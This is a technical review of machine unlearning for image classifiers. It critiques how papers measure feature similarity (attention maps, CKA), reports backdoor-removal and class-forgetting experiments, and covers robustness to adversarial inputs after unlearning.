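Qin and colleagues describe their feature distance as a relative error, but their formula sums absolute differences over the layers without normalising them, so layers with large activations dominate the total. In the GPT-2 test, some of the very large gap between the incompetent-teacher student and their own student may therefore come from larger activations rather than different features.

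### The limit on map distance

For two vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1,

$$\|a-b\|^2=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2-2\,a\cdot b=2(1-\cos\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The squared distance between unit-length maps is therefore twice their cosine distance. In the worked example the maps are (1, 1, 8, 1) and (8, 1, 1, 1), with a cosine of 18/67, or 0.27. The squared distance is 1.46 and the distance 1.21.

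The cosine similarity between two attention maps cannot be negative, so the distance between them is at most $\sqrt2$. The distance reaches $\sqrt2$ only if no position is active in both maps. Summed over three layers, it is at most $3\sqrt2 \approx 4.24$.

The distance between two unit-length attention maps cannot exceed 1.41 at a single layer, but the smallest difference Wang and colleagues list for any dataset is 1.53. They must therefore have measured something other than the average single-layer distance in their loss. Adding up unit-length distances across layers would not explain all their figures either. They list differences of up to 15.65 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but their network for that dataset has two convolutional and two pooling layers, and the sum over all four could not exceed 5.66. If they left the maps unscaled, the figures also depend on how strong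 each network's activations are.

Minimising the distance has a slightly different effect from minimising its square. As the student gets close to the teacher, the gradient of the squared distance shrinks towards zero, while the gradient of the plain distance stays about as large until the match is exact. This matters most when the original model is the teacher, because the student then starts at an exact match and a squared loss hardly resists the first small changes. Wang and colleagues use the plain distance. Qin and colleagues write a squared loss in their overview and a plain one in the final objective.

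### The power in the attention map

In the worked example, the distance between the two maps grows with the power $q$, from 0.97 at $q=1$ to 1.21 at $q=2$ and 1.37 at $q=4$, which is close to the limit.

Raising the power $q$ can increase or decrease the distance. Suppose a channel has two positions, and the activations are (1, 4) in the teacher and (2, 4) in the student, so only the weak response differs. The distance is 0.22 at $q=1$, 0.18 at $q=2$ and 0.06 at $q=4$. Higher powers give more weight to a peak that has moved and less to changes in weak responses. In Zagoruyko and Komodakis's maps, the details of an object's shape disappeared as the power rose.

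In their distillation tests the choice of power made little difference to accuracy. Li and colleagues compared powers when removing a backdoor whose trigger was a small checkerboard in the corner of the image. They also compared summing over channels with averaging over them. After five passes through the clean data, the results were:

| Map | Backdoor success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
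| Average, $q=1$ | 12.28 | 81.50 |
| Sum, $q=1$ | 6.89 | 81.46 |
| Average, $q=2$ | 4.60 | 81.30 |
| Sum, $q=2$ | 4.21 | 81.55 |

They chose the sum of squares as the best overall. But an average is the sum divided by the number of channels, and scaling the map to unit length cancels that division. If their code follows their formula, summing and averaging are the same method at each power, and the gap of more than five points between them at $q=1$ is chance. When both use sums, squaring beats $q=1$ by less than three points, which is smaller than that gap. Squaring did better with both sums and averages, but the test covered only one attack on one network, and the evidence for squaring is weak.

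### What summing over channels discards

An attention map records where activation is strong but not which features are active there, so a response to fur and an equally strong response to wheels look the same.

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a measure that keeps this information. It lists the units in each network whose activations exceed a threshold, then divides the number of units on both lists by the number on at least one. With a threshold of 0.5, the teacher and the student with swapped channels in the example each have five active units. They share only two of the eight units active in at least one network, so the overlap is 25 percent even though their maps are identical. The paper combines this measure with a second overlap, computed on the most strongly activated units. It also uses cosine distance, and warns that the measures are not interchangeable.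 For instance, cosine distance shows how far an example's features have moved, but not whether the example still has the same neighbours.

Because the maps have no channel dimension, a narrow student can copy a wide teacher's maps directly, as long as their height and width match. Matching raw activations would need an extra layer to convert between the different numbers of channels.

### Pairing the units of separately trained networks

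Raw comparison also assumes that unit 5 in one network corresponds to unit 5 in the other. This is reasonable when the student starts as a copy of the teacher, but not when the two networks come from separate training runs. Swapping the two channels in the example and reordering the next layer's weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged but produces a raw squared error of 6.

Sepahvand and colleagues pair the units of an unlearned model with those of a retrained one using Git Re-Basin, an algorithm that searches for the reordering of units that brings two networks' weights or activations closest together.

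The example shows how pairing by activations works. Multiplying each teacher channel by each student channel, position by position, and adding up the results gives:

| | Student channel 1 | Student channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher channel 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Teacher channel 2 | 5 | 4 |

Pairing the channels in their existing order gives a total of 8, and pairing them crosswise gives 11. The pairing with the highest total always has the smallest squared error, which here falls from 6 to 0. In practice, the products would cover many images.

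Pairing units cannot help if two networks divide the same information among their units differently. For example, one network may have units that compute $x_1$ and $x_2$ where the other has units that compute $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. A linear readout can use either set equally well, but reordering the units cannot turn one set into the other.

### What CKA can and cannot detect

CKA avoids the pairing problem by comparing relations between images. It tabulates, for each network, how similar every image's features are to every other image's, then takes the cosine similarity of the two tables. The network with features $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the network with features $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ have a CKA of 1. *POUR* (2025) uses CKA because separately trained networks can differ by a rotation or rescaling of their features, which does not affect CKA.

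CKA can stay high even when a useful feature is lost, because it gives most weight to the directions in which features vary most. Suppose four images have the centred features (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Doubling the second feature lowers CKA to 0.86, although a readout could undo this by halving one weight. Deleting the second feature leaves CKA at 0.97, even though the last two images then have identical features and no readout could tell them apart.

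CKA also ignores any vector added equally to the features of every image in the comparison. Yong and colleagues prove that identical outputs can come from different features by adding one fixed vector to the features of every forgotten example. CKA would be 1 on the forget set alone, and also on the retain set alone, where the features are unchanged. *POUR* measures the two sets separately, so its scores could not detect this change, but measuring CKA on both sets together could.

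*POUR* combines CKA on the retain set with one of two forgetting scores. The first is the forget-set similarity to the retrained model. The second is 1 minus the forget-set similarity to the original model. This second score sets a questionable goal, because retraining may not change the features much. A retrained model with a CKA of 0.86 to the original would have a forgetting score of only 0.14. *AI Engram* (2026) also treats low similarity to the original as part of the ideal result.

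Models retrained with different random seeds have a CKA below 1 with one another, so *AI Engram* uses that value as the realistic upper limit. This limit is more useful for some networks than for others. Dolgova and colleagues found that in a small vision transformer, separately retrained models were much more similar to one another than any unlearned model was to them. In ResNet-56, a deep convolutional network, CKA between retrained models was much lower. One unlearning method matched or slightly exceeded it, so a high CKA in that network does not distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one.

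Dolgova and colleagues also object that CKA is symmetric. After unlearning, a model may have lost features that the retrained model has, or kept features that the retrained model lacks, and a symmetric score cannot distinguish these cases. Their measure compares the models in each direction. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) instead pairs CKA with a test of whether the features still transfer to other tasks, which could reveal the loss of a useful feature that CKA does not detect.

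### A measure of sensitivity

All these measures compare activations on given images, but none measures how quickly the activations change when the image does. Models A and C from the one-unit example therefore match perfectly on the training inputs under every measure, although only C is sensitive to $x_2$.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis also propose a second kind of attention map that could help, the gradient of the loss with respect to each input pixel. It shows where a small change in the image would most affect the loss. For an alignment loss meant to protect adversarial accuracy, this map is a more direct target than a map of activations. The slopes of A's output are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, while C's are 1 and 10, so comparing slopes separates the models even on the training inputs. However, their map uses the loss rather than the output, and its gradients fade on examples that the network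 already fits almost perfectly. It also needs a second backward pass through the network. Wang and colleagues adopted only the activation maps.

### Which distance trains the better student?

Wang et al. and Qin et al. each use one kind of distance for unlearning, and neither compares it with another with all else equal. The available comparisons come from distillation and backdoor removal, so they are indirect evidence for unlearning.

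In Zagoruyko and Komodakis's distillation tests on CIFAR-10, matching the teacher's attention maps lowered the student's error by 0.45 to 0.84 points across four student-teacher pairs, compared with 0.07 to 0.33 for matching raw activations. Matching only the teacher's outputs did better than matching maps in two pairs, and matching both outputs and maps gave the lowest error in three.

Li and colleagues found a far larger difference when they removed the checkerboard backdoor. Matching attention maps left a backdoor success rate of 3.81 percent, while matching raw activations left 98.44 percent. Clean accuracy was similar, at 81.85 and 82.66 percent. Fine-tuning with no alignment reduced the success rate to 17.18 percent, so raw matching apparently kept the student from forgetting the backdoor.

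They explain this by arguing that clean images barely activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so matching raw activations on clean images does little to train those neurons. They argue that a map, which combines all channels, passes a training signal to these neurons even when they are inactive. The formula does not support this second claim, because with $q=2$ the gradient that reaches an activation through the map is proportional to the activation itself, and is therefore zero for an inactive neuron. Such a neuron can change only indirectly, when earlier layers change its input.

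Alternatively, raw matching may have been too strong. The backdoored student and its fine-tuned teacher probably have similar activations on clean images, so a heavily weighted raw loss would keep the student close to its starting state, with the backdoor intact. Li and colleagues do not give the weight they used for raw activations. The two losses have different scales, so giving them the same weight would not have made them equally strong.

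This result suggests that unlearning should use raw matching only where the old features should stay. Raw matching tends to limit how much the student changes, which may be an advantage on the retain set.

### Which layers?

Several findings suggest that forgetting happens in the later layers. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) measured CKA layer by layer on CIFAR-100 and found that both retraining and unlearning mainly changed the later layers and left the early ones largely the same. The unlearned model's features were not always closer to the retrained model's than the original model's were. The paper concludes that successful unlearning does not require the retrained model's internal features. That is reasonable if success means matching the retrained model's behaviour, but matching behaviour does not show that the unlearned model is safe from an attacker who can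 read its features.

Qin and colleagues also found that their corrections worked about as well in the deep layers alone as in every layer, and worse in the shallow layers alone. They recommend all layers for the best results and deep layers to save time. Their method trains only the corrections, so correcting only the deep layers left the early layers unchanged. A method that trains the whole network but applies the alignment loss only to deep layers could still change the early ones. The ablation measured accuracy and distance between outputs, so the same layers may not be best for robustness.

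Early attention maps have fine spatial detail but respond to simple patterns such as edges, while late maps respond to whole objects at a coarse resolution. On ImageNet pictures, a ResNet's last map has only 7 by 7 positions. A ResNet is built from residual blocks, which are short groups of layers with a bypass around them. Zagoruyko and Komodakis suggest applying the loss after every block if the networks have the same depth, and after each larger group of blocks if they don't.

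Relations between layers may also matter. Most of the gain in Xia and colleagues' backdoor tests came from training the student to reproduce the teacher's distances between maps in different layers, which lowered the attack's success rate from 5.70 to 3.03 percent. But this step also changed the normalisation. The ordinary map distance uses unit-length maps, while the distances between layers use unscaled ones, so they also reflect how strong each layer's activations are. The improvement could come from the relations between layers, the restored scale, or both.

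### How much weight should alignment have?

Li and colleagues tuned the weight separately for each attack. A higher weight removed more of the backdoor, but at 50,000 the student lost more than 50 percent of its clean accuracy. They advise raising the weight until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level.

A weight that large is hard to reconcile with the printed loss. Three map distances add up to at most 4.24, and random guessing among ten classes gives a classification loss of about 2.3, so a weight in the thousands would normally make the classification loss negligible. The weight would make more sense if the code averages the squared differences over all positions in the map, because that average cannot exceed 0.002 for a map of 32 by 32 positions. A weight from one paper is therefore of little use in another without the same averaging.

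The map distance's effect on accuracy also depends on the amount of clean data. When Xia and colleagues used 5 percent of the clean training images, accuracy was 79.04 percent with the map distance and 79.31 percent with fine-tuning alone. With 1 percent of the images, it was 64.06 percent with the map distance and 76.04 percent without it. Li and colleagues report that, at 1 percent, accuracy fell 4.69 points from the original backdoored model, while Xia and colleagues' version of the same method lost 17.6 points. Tuning may explain much of the difference.

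Qin and colleagues multiply the feature loss by $\gamma$ and the output loss by $1-\gamma$, so their test of $\gamma$ always lowers one weight as it raises the other. When accuracy hardly changes, the feature loss may be making up for the weaker output loss, or neither may matter much. Varying the feature loss's weight while keeping the output loss's weight fixed would separate these explanations.

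Methods also differ in how they combine layers. Li and colleagues add the distances, so including more layers strengthens the overall alignment. Xia and colleagues average the map distances, and Qin and colleagues divide their feature loss by the number of layers, so the total weight stays steady but each layer's share shrinks as layers are added.

An average can also hide a large local change. Map distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3 in four layers have the same average as 0.4 in every layer, but a map at a distance of 1.3 has almost nothing in common with the teacher's. Similarly, if the maps for 99 images match perfectly and one reaches the maximum distance, the average is only 0.014. Adversarial attacks target the inputs on which a model is weakest, so the largest distances, listed by layer and by image, would be more informative than the mean.

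## What did the attention map experiments find?

Wang and colleagues tested their method on three image collections, using LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network) for the handwritten digits of MNIST, ResNet32 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet56 for CIFAR-100. They divided the training images evenly among the users of a federated system. This makes deletion easier than it often is in practice, because the other users hold much the same mix of images as the user who asks for deletion.

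They compared their student with a retrained model and with students from two other methods. The incompetent-teacher method of Chundawat and colleagues matches only outputs. Neural Attention Distillation, the backdoor defence of Li and colleagues, aligns attention maps on clean images and has no loss on the forget set. Neither comparison isolates the effect of aligning maps, because the methods differ in other ways too. The incompetent-teacher method, for example, also has a competent teacher, uses 30 percent of the retain set, and lacks the hard loss that raises the student's error on forgotten images.

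### Forgetting backdoored images

For sample unlearning, Wang and colleagues planted a trigger in 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 percent of the training images, trained a model on all the data, and then used each method to make the model forget the images with the trigger. None of these tests therefore involved forgetting ordinary photographs, which are what most privacy requests would concern.

The new method's backdoor success rate was close to the retrained model's on all three datasets. Its accuracy was the highest of the approximate methods on MNIST and about equal to the retrained model's on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the method was slightly less accurate than the incompetent-teacher student, which had no alignment loss. Wang and colleagues also found that its predictions were closer to the retrained model's than those of the other methods at every deletion rate, as measured by Euclidean distance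 and by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence.

### Forgetting whole classes

In the class unlearning tests, each method had to forget either one class or a fifth of the classes. Each cell gives accuracy on the retained classes, then on the forgotten ones, in percent:

| Dataset and classes forgotten | Original | Retrained | Incompetent teacher | Neural Attention Distillation | New method |
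|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 98.24 / 99.74 | 98.64 / 0 | 97.42 / 0.09 | 96.54 / 29.16 | 97.54 / 0 |
| MNIST, 2 | 98.36 / 98.85 | 98.94 / 0 | 98.29 / 0.47 | 95.75 / 27.13 | 97.90 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 86.01 / 94.80 | 78.90 / 0 | 77.30 / 4.60 | 76.30 / 24.20 | 78.78 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 86.68 / 87.75 | 78.65 / 0 | 77.20 / 8.59 | 75.23 / 22.20 | 78.84 / 0 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 61.81 / 70.00 | 61.35 / 0 | 62.16 / 0 | 57.29 / 7.00 | 61.30 / 0 |
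| CIFAR-100, 20 | 61.81 / 60.65 | 59.61 / 0 | 57.91 / 17.13 | 53.17 / 30.95 | 58.61 / 15.38 |

The new method did best on CIFAR-10. With one class forgotten, its accuracy on the other nine was 78.78 percent, close to the retrained model's 78.90 and above the incompetent-teacher student's 77.30. Its accuracy on the retained classes was higher than the incompetent-teacher student's in four of the six rows and lower in the other two, with an average lead of less than half a point. Wang and colleagues give no error bars, so a lead that small could be due to chance.

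The new method also forgot more completely, with zero accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class compared with 4.60 percent for the incompetent-teacher student. Chundawat and colleagues found a similar 4.22 percent with a ResNet-18, which they attribute to the student learning the untrained teacher's random predictions. The new method's zero is no evidence that aligning the maps helped, because its hard loss directly penalises the correct label. Deleting the class's output unit would also give zero accuracy, as *Forgetting by Rewriting* points out, and would leave every hidden layer unchanged.

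Neural Attention Distillation is a weak baseline here because it was designed to remove backdoors, and its loss has no term for removing a class.

### A surprisingly poor retrained model

The retrained CIFAR-10 model is a doubtful standard. Its accuracy on the nine retained classes was 78.90 percent, seven points below the original model's, although choosing among nine classes should be slightly easier than among ten. When Chundawat and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class, retraining raised accuracy on the others from 77.86 to 78.32 percent with a ResNet-18 and from 82.64 to 85.90 percent with another convolutional network. In *Goldfish*, Wang and colleagues had used a ResNet32 that reached 92.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

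The simplest explanation is that the retrained model had too little training. If so, matching it is weak evidence that the method works well. Compared with the original model, the new method's student lost 7.2 points of accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep, and the incompetent-teacher student lost 8.7. In Chundawat and colleagues' test, the incompetent-teacher student gained 0.6 points with the ResNet-18 and lost 0.9 with the other network.

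### Are the attention maps closer to a retrained model's?

Wang and colleagues also measured how far each model's attention maps were from the retrained model's. This is their most direct evidence about internal features. Each cell gives the difference on backdoored images, then on clean ones:

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.57 / 4.59 | 6.63 / 6.49 | 3.59 / 3.68 |
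| Incompetent teacher | 13.45 / 15.65 | 5.42 / 5.80 | 2.78 / 3.15 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 2.57 / 2.65 | 2.98 / 3.66 | 2.66 / 2.99 |
| New method | 1.53 / 1.56 | 1.78 / 1.72 | 2.36 / 2.46 |

If matching only outputs disturbs a model's internal processing, the attention maps of a student trained with the incompetent-teacher method should be further from the retrained model's maps than the original model's were. This happened on MNIST, where the difference on backdoored images roughly tripled, from 4.57 to 13.45. On the other two datasets, the student's maps were closer to the retrained model's than the original model's were, with the difference falling from 6.63 to 5.42 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.59 to 2.78 on CIFAR-100.

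The new method had the smallest map differences on all three datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller map differences lead to better accuracy and robustness, but their other results do not fit this well. Neural Attention Distillation had smaller map differences than the incompetent-teacher method on every dataset, yet in all six rows of the class unlearning tests it was less accurate on the retained classes and forgot less. The models in the two tests had different forget sets, so these results do not strictly contradict the conclusion, but map differences poorly predict which of these two methods performs better.

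The original model differs from the retrained one by nearly the same amount on backdoored and clean images, and on MNIST and CIFAR-100 the difference is slightly larger on clean images. This is also puzzling, because a backdoor is supposed to draw a network's response to the trigger, which should make the difference much larger on backdoored images. Something other than the trigger must account for most of the difference.

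One possible explanation is chance in training. Dolgova and colleagues note that a feature found in one network may not reappear in another trained with a different random seed, so they compare sets of 20 retrained models with sets of 20 unlearned ones. *Forgetting by Rewriting* likewise compares an unlearned model with several models retrained with different seeds. Wang and colleagues do not report the difference between two retrained models. If two such models typically differed by 1.7 on CIFAR-10, the new method's student would be as close as could be expected, but if they typically differed by 5, it would be strangely close to the one retrained model in the comparison.

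It is also unclear why the alignment loss would have this effect. The loss pulls the student's maps towards those of an untrained network, and the student never trains on the retrained model's maps. Recovery training on retained images might have brought the student's maps closer to the retrained model's. To test that, Wang and colleagues would have had to measure the maps before and after recovery.

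### How could the differences be so large?

These figures are too large to be averages of the single-layer distance in the alignment loss, which never exceeds 1.41. Summing that distance over ResNet32's 15 residual blocks could explain the CIFAR-10 figures, but LeNet-5 has too few layers for such a sum to reach 13.45. Wang and colleagues may instead have summed the distances over images. The distances for twelve images could total 15.65 at a single layer, and the ranking would still be valid if they measured every method on the same images. They may also have left the maps unscaled. The incompetent-teacher student could then have a large difference on MNIST only because its activations were stronger.

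The evidence that output-only matching disturbs the maps comes only from MNIST, where the figures are hardest to reconcile with the stated distance. *RULER* offers some independent support. It found that an incompetent teacher moved forgotten records unusually far in networks for tabular data, but it measured their distance from retained records, not from a retrained model's features.

### What happens without the alignment loss?

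To see what each part of the loss contributes, Wang and colleagues removed one part at a time and trained a ResNet32 to forget backdoored CIFAR-10 images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then backdoor success, in percent:

| Passes | Full loss | No distillation loss | No alignment loss | No hard loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.20 / 1.58 | 50.59 / 0.63 | 58.04 / 7.91 | 88.70 / 58.23 |
| 10 | 77.37 / 0.95 | 30.52 / 0 | 28.57 / 0 | 87.71 / 74.05 |
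| 15 | 74.94 / 0 | 10.00 / 0 | 10.00 / 0 | 86.32 / 76.90 |
| 20 | 66.28 / 0 | 10.00 / 0 | 10.00 / 0 | 86.87 / 84.49 |

This comparison is the paper's best evidence that alignment helps. After five passes, the student trained without alignment had lost 26 points more clean accuracy than the student trained with the full loss. The backdoor succeeded 7.91 percent of the time on the student without alignment and 1.58 percent of the time on the other. All the non-zero backdoor rates in the table are multiples of 1/316, so the test set probably had 316 images. In that case, the backdoor worked on 25 images without alignment and 5 with it.

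The two students also differed in how their losses were weighted. The full loss gave each of its three parts a weight of 0.33. When Wang and colleagues removed one part, they raised the weights of the other two to 0.5, which increased the weight of the hard loss by about half. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the alignment loss.

The change in weights probably explains only part of the 26 points. Raising both remaining weights by half is roughly like raising the learning rate by half. In a separate test with the alignment loss in place, doubling the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.01 lowered the result by only 3.5 points. Adam, the optimiser Wang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, also offsets much of the effect of rescaling the loss. However, a student without alignment may be more sensitive to such changes, and only a run with the original weights would show how much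 the change in weights contributed.

Alignment may protect features, or it may simply restrain the hard loss. Removing the distillation loss, which depends only on outputs, did even more damage after five passes than removing alignment, leaving 50.59 percent accuracy. Without either one, the student's accuracy fell to chance by the fifteenth pass. Both losses give the student a fixed target, so any reasonably strong term that does so might have helped. Wang and colleagues similarly write that both losses restrain the hard loss. The result does not show that attention maps are a particularly good choice, because they did not try replacing alignment with another restraint of the same strength.

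Alignment also slows the drop in accuracy but doesn't stop it. With the full loss, accuracy fell from 84.20 percent after five passes to 66.28 percent after twenty. Backdoor success was already below 2 percent after five passes, so the last fifteen lowered accuracy with very little extra forgetting. The method depends on stopping at the right time, which requires clean images for checking accuracy.

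Without the hard loss, the student stayed accurate but kept the backdoor. This suggests that aligning its attention maps with an untrained network's is less harmful than it might seem, at least over twenty passes, but does little to remove a backdoor. Backdoor success rose from 58 to 84 percent during training, even though neither remaining loss rewards the attacker's label. The penalty that keeps the student's weights near the original model's may have gradually restored the backdoor.

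### How much do the other safeguards matter?

Wang and colleagues also varied the learning rate, the bound on the hard loss and the weight penalty. These are some of the results on backdoored images, again with clean accuracy first and backdoor success second:

| Safeguard | Weaker | Chosen | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.05: 66.11 / 0 | 0.005: 85.44 / 2.44 | 0.0005: 88.68 / 77.53 |
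| Bound on the hard loss | 25: 73.33 / 0 | 15: 83.50 / 2.34 | 5: 87.72 / 74.37 |
| Weight penalty | 0: 74.77 / 0 | 0.4: 79.27 / 1.32 | 1: 82.15 / 76.46 |

With every safeguard, a setting that is too weak removes the backdoor but lowers the student's accuracy, while one that is too strong lets the backdoor survive. The useful range can be narrow. For example, raising the weight penalty from 0.8 to 1 increased backdoor success from 17 to 76 percent. A developer would need examples of the trigger to find the right setting.

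These tests also give a rough idea of how much the results vary. If Wang and colleagues kept the other settings at their chosen values each time, the three results in the "Chosen" column come from the same configuration, yet their accuracies range from 79.27 to 85.44 percent. Either the other settings differed or repeated runs can vary by about six points. If runs vary that much, none of the new method's leads over the incompetent teacher in the class unlearning tests is convincing, since the largest is 1.64 points. The 26-point effect of removing alignment would still be too large to dismiss.

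### What did "robustness" mean in these experiments?

Wang and colleagues use backdoor success as evidence of robustness. Li and colleagues use "robustness" in a similar way, but their defender differs in having a few clean images and not knowing which training images the attacker poisoned. A fall in backdoor success in their experiments therefore shows that the repaired network resists a trigger the defender never identified.

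In the unlearning experiments, the student trains directly on the poisoned images to forget them, so a lower backdoor success rate measures forgetting. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) describes the same kind of test as a test of data forgetting. Its attacker puts a small white square in the corner of MNIST digits and labels them all "9". The paper also sets the stricter standard that the unlearned model should identify the digit correctly despite the square. Backdoor success alone does not measure this, since a model that classifies every marked 4 as a 7 would have a success rate of zero on those images.

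A low attack success rate can also overstate how much a model has forgotten. *Forgetting by Rewriting* edited one layer of a backdoored ResNet-18 and reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to between 1.5 and 7.8 percent. The earlier layers still stored the trigger, and the backdoor returned after one to ten training steps. In one case, a single step on 120 clean images and 8 poisoned ones restored it, while the attack's success rate on a model that had never had the backdoor stayed near zero. The attack had similar success rates on Wang and colleagues' student model, but they did not test whether its backdoor would return. This matters in federated learning because training continues after a deletion, and another user could still supply poisoned images.

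Wang and colleagues' last experiments concern Skyeye, a tool that trains an image generator with the help of an unlearned classifier. If the generator can no longer draw a forgotten digit, the classifier has presumably lost its knowledge of that digit. They produced the unlearned classifier for the main demonstration by retraining, so the demonstration shows how Skyeye works but does not test attention map alignment.

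None of these experiments tested the models on adversarial or corrupted images. The large benefit of alignment in the loss comparison was in accuracy on clean images, but a student can keep that accuracy and still be easy to fool with small changes to its inputs.

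## Do unlearned image classifiers withstand adversarial and corrupted inputs?

Few papers report attacks on an image classifier after unlearning, and none appears to compare two students that differ only in whether they were trained with an alignment loss. The available evidence comes from tests of other unlearning methods and from work on robust training without unlearning.

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute how each pixel affects the loss $\ell$. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

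$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\big)$$

In the one-unit example, model A computes $x_1$ and model C computes $x_1+10x_2$, and their outputs match on every training input. If a higher output means a higher loss, FGSM with $\epsilon=0.1$ raises A's output by 0.1 and C's by 1.1.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the image back within the size limit whenever a step exceeds it. It usually finds more errors than FGSM. *AutoAttack* runs four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. This helps expose models that seem robust only because their gradients are uninformative. Many CIFAR-10 tests limit the change in each pixel to 8/255 (about 3%) of its range.

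### Adversarial accuracy after unlearning

Liang and Li tested whether *grokked* networks are more robust than others after unlearning. Grokking is a sharp improvement on new data that comes long after a network has fitted its training set. They took two versions of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, an early checkpoint and a grokked one from around step 500,000, and made each forget some of the images in two classes. Gradient ascent only raises the loss on the forget set, while a second method, $\nabla\tau$, also trains on retained images. Accuracy on attacked test images, in percent, was:

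| Perturbation $\epsilon$ | Gradient ascent, grokked | Gradient ascent, early | $\nabla\tau$, grokked | $\nabla\tau$, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.20 | 18.1 | 11.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Liang and Li conclude that grokked models keep their robustness advantage. But they do not report adversarial accuracy before unlearning or for a retrained model, so we cannot tell how much unlearning reduced robustness. The grokked network was also more accurate on clean images from the start, at 81 percent versus 74 percent. The strength of the attack is unclear too, because they call it PGD in the text and FGSM in the table.

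The gradient ascent results are odd because accuracy hardly falls when the perturbation becomes four times larger. A successful attack on a working ten-class classifier should push accuracy well below 10 percent, as it did after $\nabla\tau$. But a model that gives almost every image the same label scores about 10 percent under any attack. In Liang and Li's main tests, gradient ascent left models in roughly that state when the forget set was half of the two classes, with clean accuracy of 16 percent for the grokked network and 12 percent for the early one. They do not say which forget set they used for the attacks. If it was that one, the seven-point gap at $\epsilon=0.20$ compares two models that barely work. A single large FGSM step can also overshoot, which could help explain the flat results. The gap after $\nabla\tau$ is easier to interpret, but it is less than one point.

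Another of their measurements suggests that unlearning changes how a network behaves around images it should retain. These networks divide the space of possible images into regions and compute a linear function within each. *Local complexity* estimates how many region boundaries pass close to an image, so a higher value means a rougher function. Around retained images, it rose from 7.4 to 15.2 in the grokked ResNet and from 28.0 to 35.4 in the early one. A rougher function may be easier to attack, but local complexity does not measure this directly.

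*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) attacked models with FGSM and PGD after they had forgotten a class, and compared them with a retrained network. Its method, DAMP, removes directions specific to the forgotten class from the network's features. Under both attacks, the other methods were more vulnerable than DAMP, whose accuracy on the retained classes was closer to the retrained network's.

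This supports the idea that some unlearning methods make a model more fragile than the loss of data alone would. It is weaker evidence that protecting the features prevents the damage, because DAMP differs from the other methods in many ways. DAMP also kept accuracy on the forgotten class at zero under attack, but this is a weak test of forgetting because standard attacks push predictions away from the correct label. They would rarely make a model predict that label when it didn't already.

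### Does a robust model stay robust after unlearning?

*AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) uses adversarial examples to make a model forget images. For each image to be forgotten, it finds a slightly altered copy that the model misclassifies, running a 50-step PGD attack and doubling the limit on the size of the alteration until the attack succeeds. It then fine-tunes the model on these copies with the wrong labels, usually together with the original images. Training on two nearly identical images with different labels lowers the model's confidence in the original, just as a retrained model is less confident on images it was not trained on.

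When AMUN unlearned a random 10 percent of CIFAR-10, a strong membership inference attack scored 50.2, where random guessing would score 50. Test accuracy was 93.5 percent, compared with 94.3 percent for retraining.

AMUN trains the model on altered images with wrong labels, whereas adversarial training gives similar images their correct labels. AMUN could therefore weaken the model around the forgotten images and others like them.

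Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also applied AMUN to networks that were already robust. Some were trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and others had a limited *Lipschitz constant*, which caps how fast the output can change as the input changes. AMUN removed 10 percent of the training set from the Lipschitz-limited networks without access to the retained data. The membership attack then scored 49.6 and clean accuracy was 87.6 percent, compared with an attack score of 50.0 and accuracy of 89.0 percent for retraining.

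The experiment shows that a robust network can forget, but these figures don't measure its robustness afterwards. Before unlearning, more than 97 percent of adversarial examples lay further from their original images in the robust networks than in ordinary ones. Measuring those distances again after unlearning would show whether robustness had declined.

### Altered copies of forgotten images

*The Unseen Threat* asks whether small changes to a forgotten image can reveal that a model is unlearned rather than retrained. Its main proposition assumes that the two models are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-close, the privacy-based standard introduced earlier. It treats images as points on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions and assumes that the models agree on at most half of the sphere. Then, with probability at least

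$$\frac{2\delta}{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}\left\{1-O\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\,\exp\!\left(-2\varepsilon-\frac{d-1}{2}\tau^2\right)\right]\right\}$$

they disagree on the image itself or on some altered copy within distance $\tau$.

The proof relies on the fact that if a region covers half of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every other point on the surface lies close to it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the factor $\exp(-(d-1)\tau^2/2)$ falls from 0.25 at $\tau=0.03$ to about two in ten million at $\tau=0.1$, where the part in braces is almost 1.

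The paper calls such disagreement "inevitable", but the factor in front can be tiny. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$, it is about 3 in 100,000. The proposition therefore shows that the usual guarantee allows disagreement on altered images, not that such disagreement is common.

To measure residual knowledge in practice, the paper uses a ratio. For a forgotten image with label $y$, an unlearned model $m$ and a retrained model $a$, it is

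$$r_\tau=\frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]}$$

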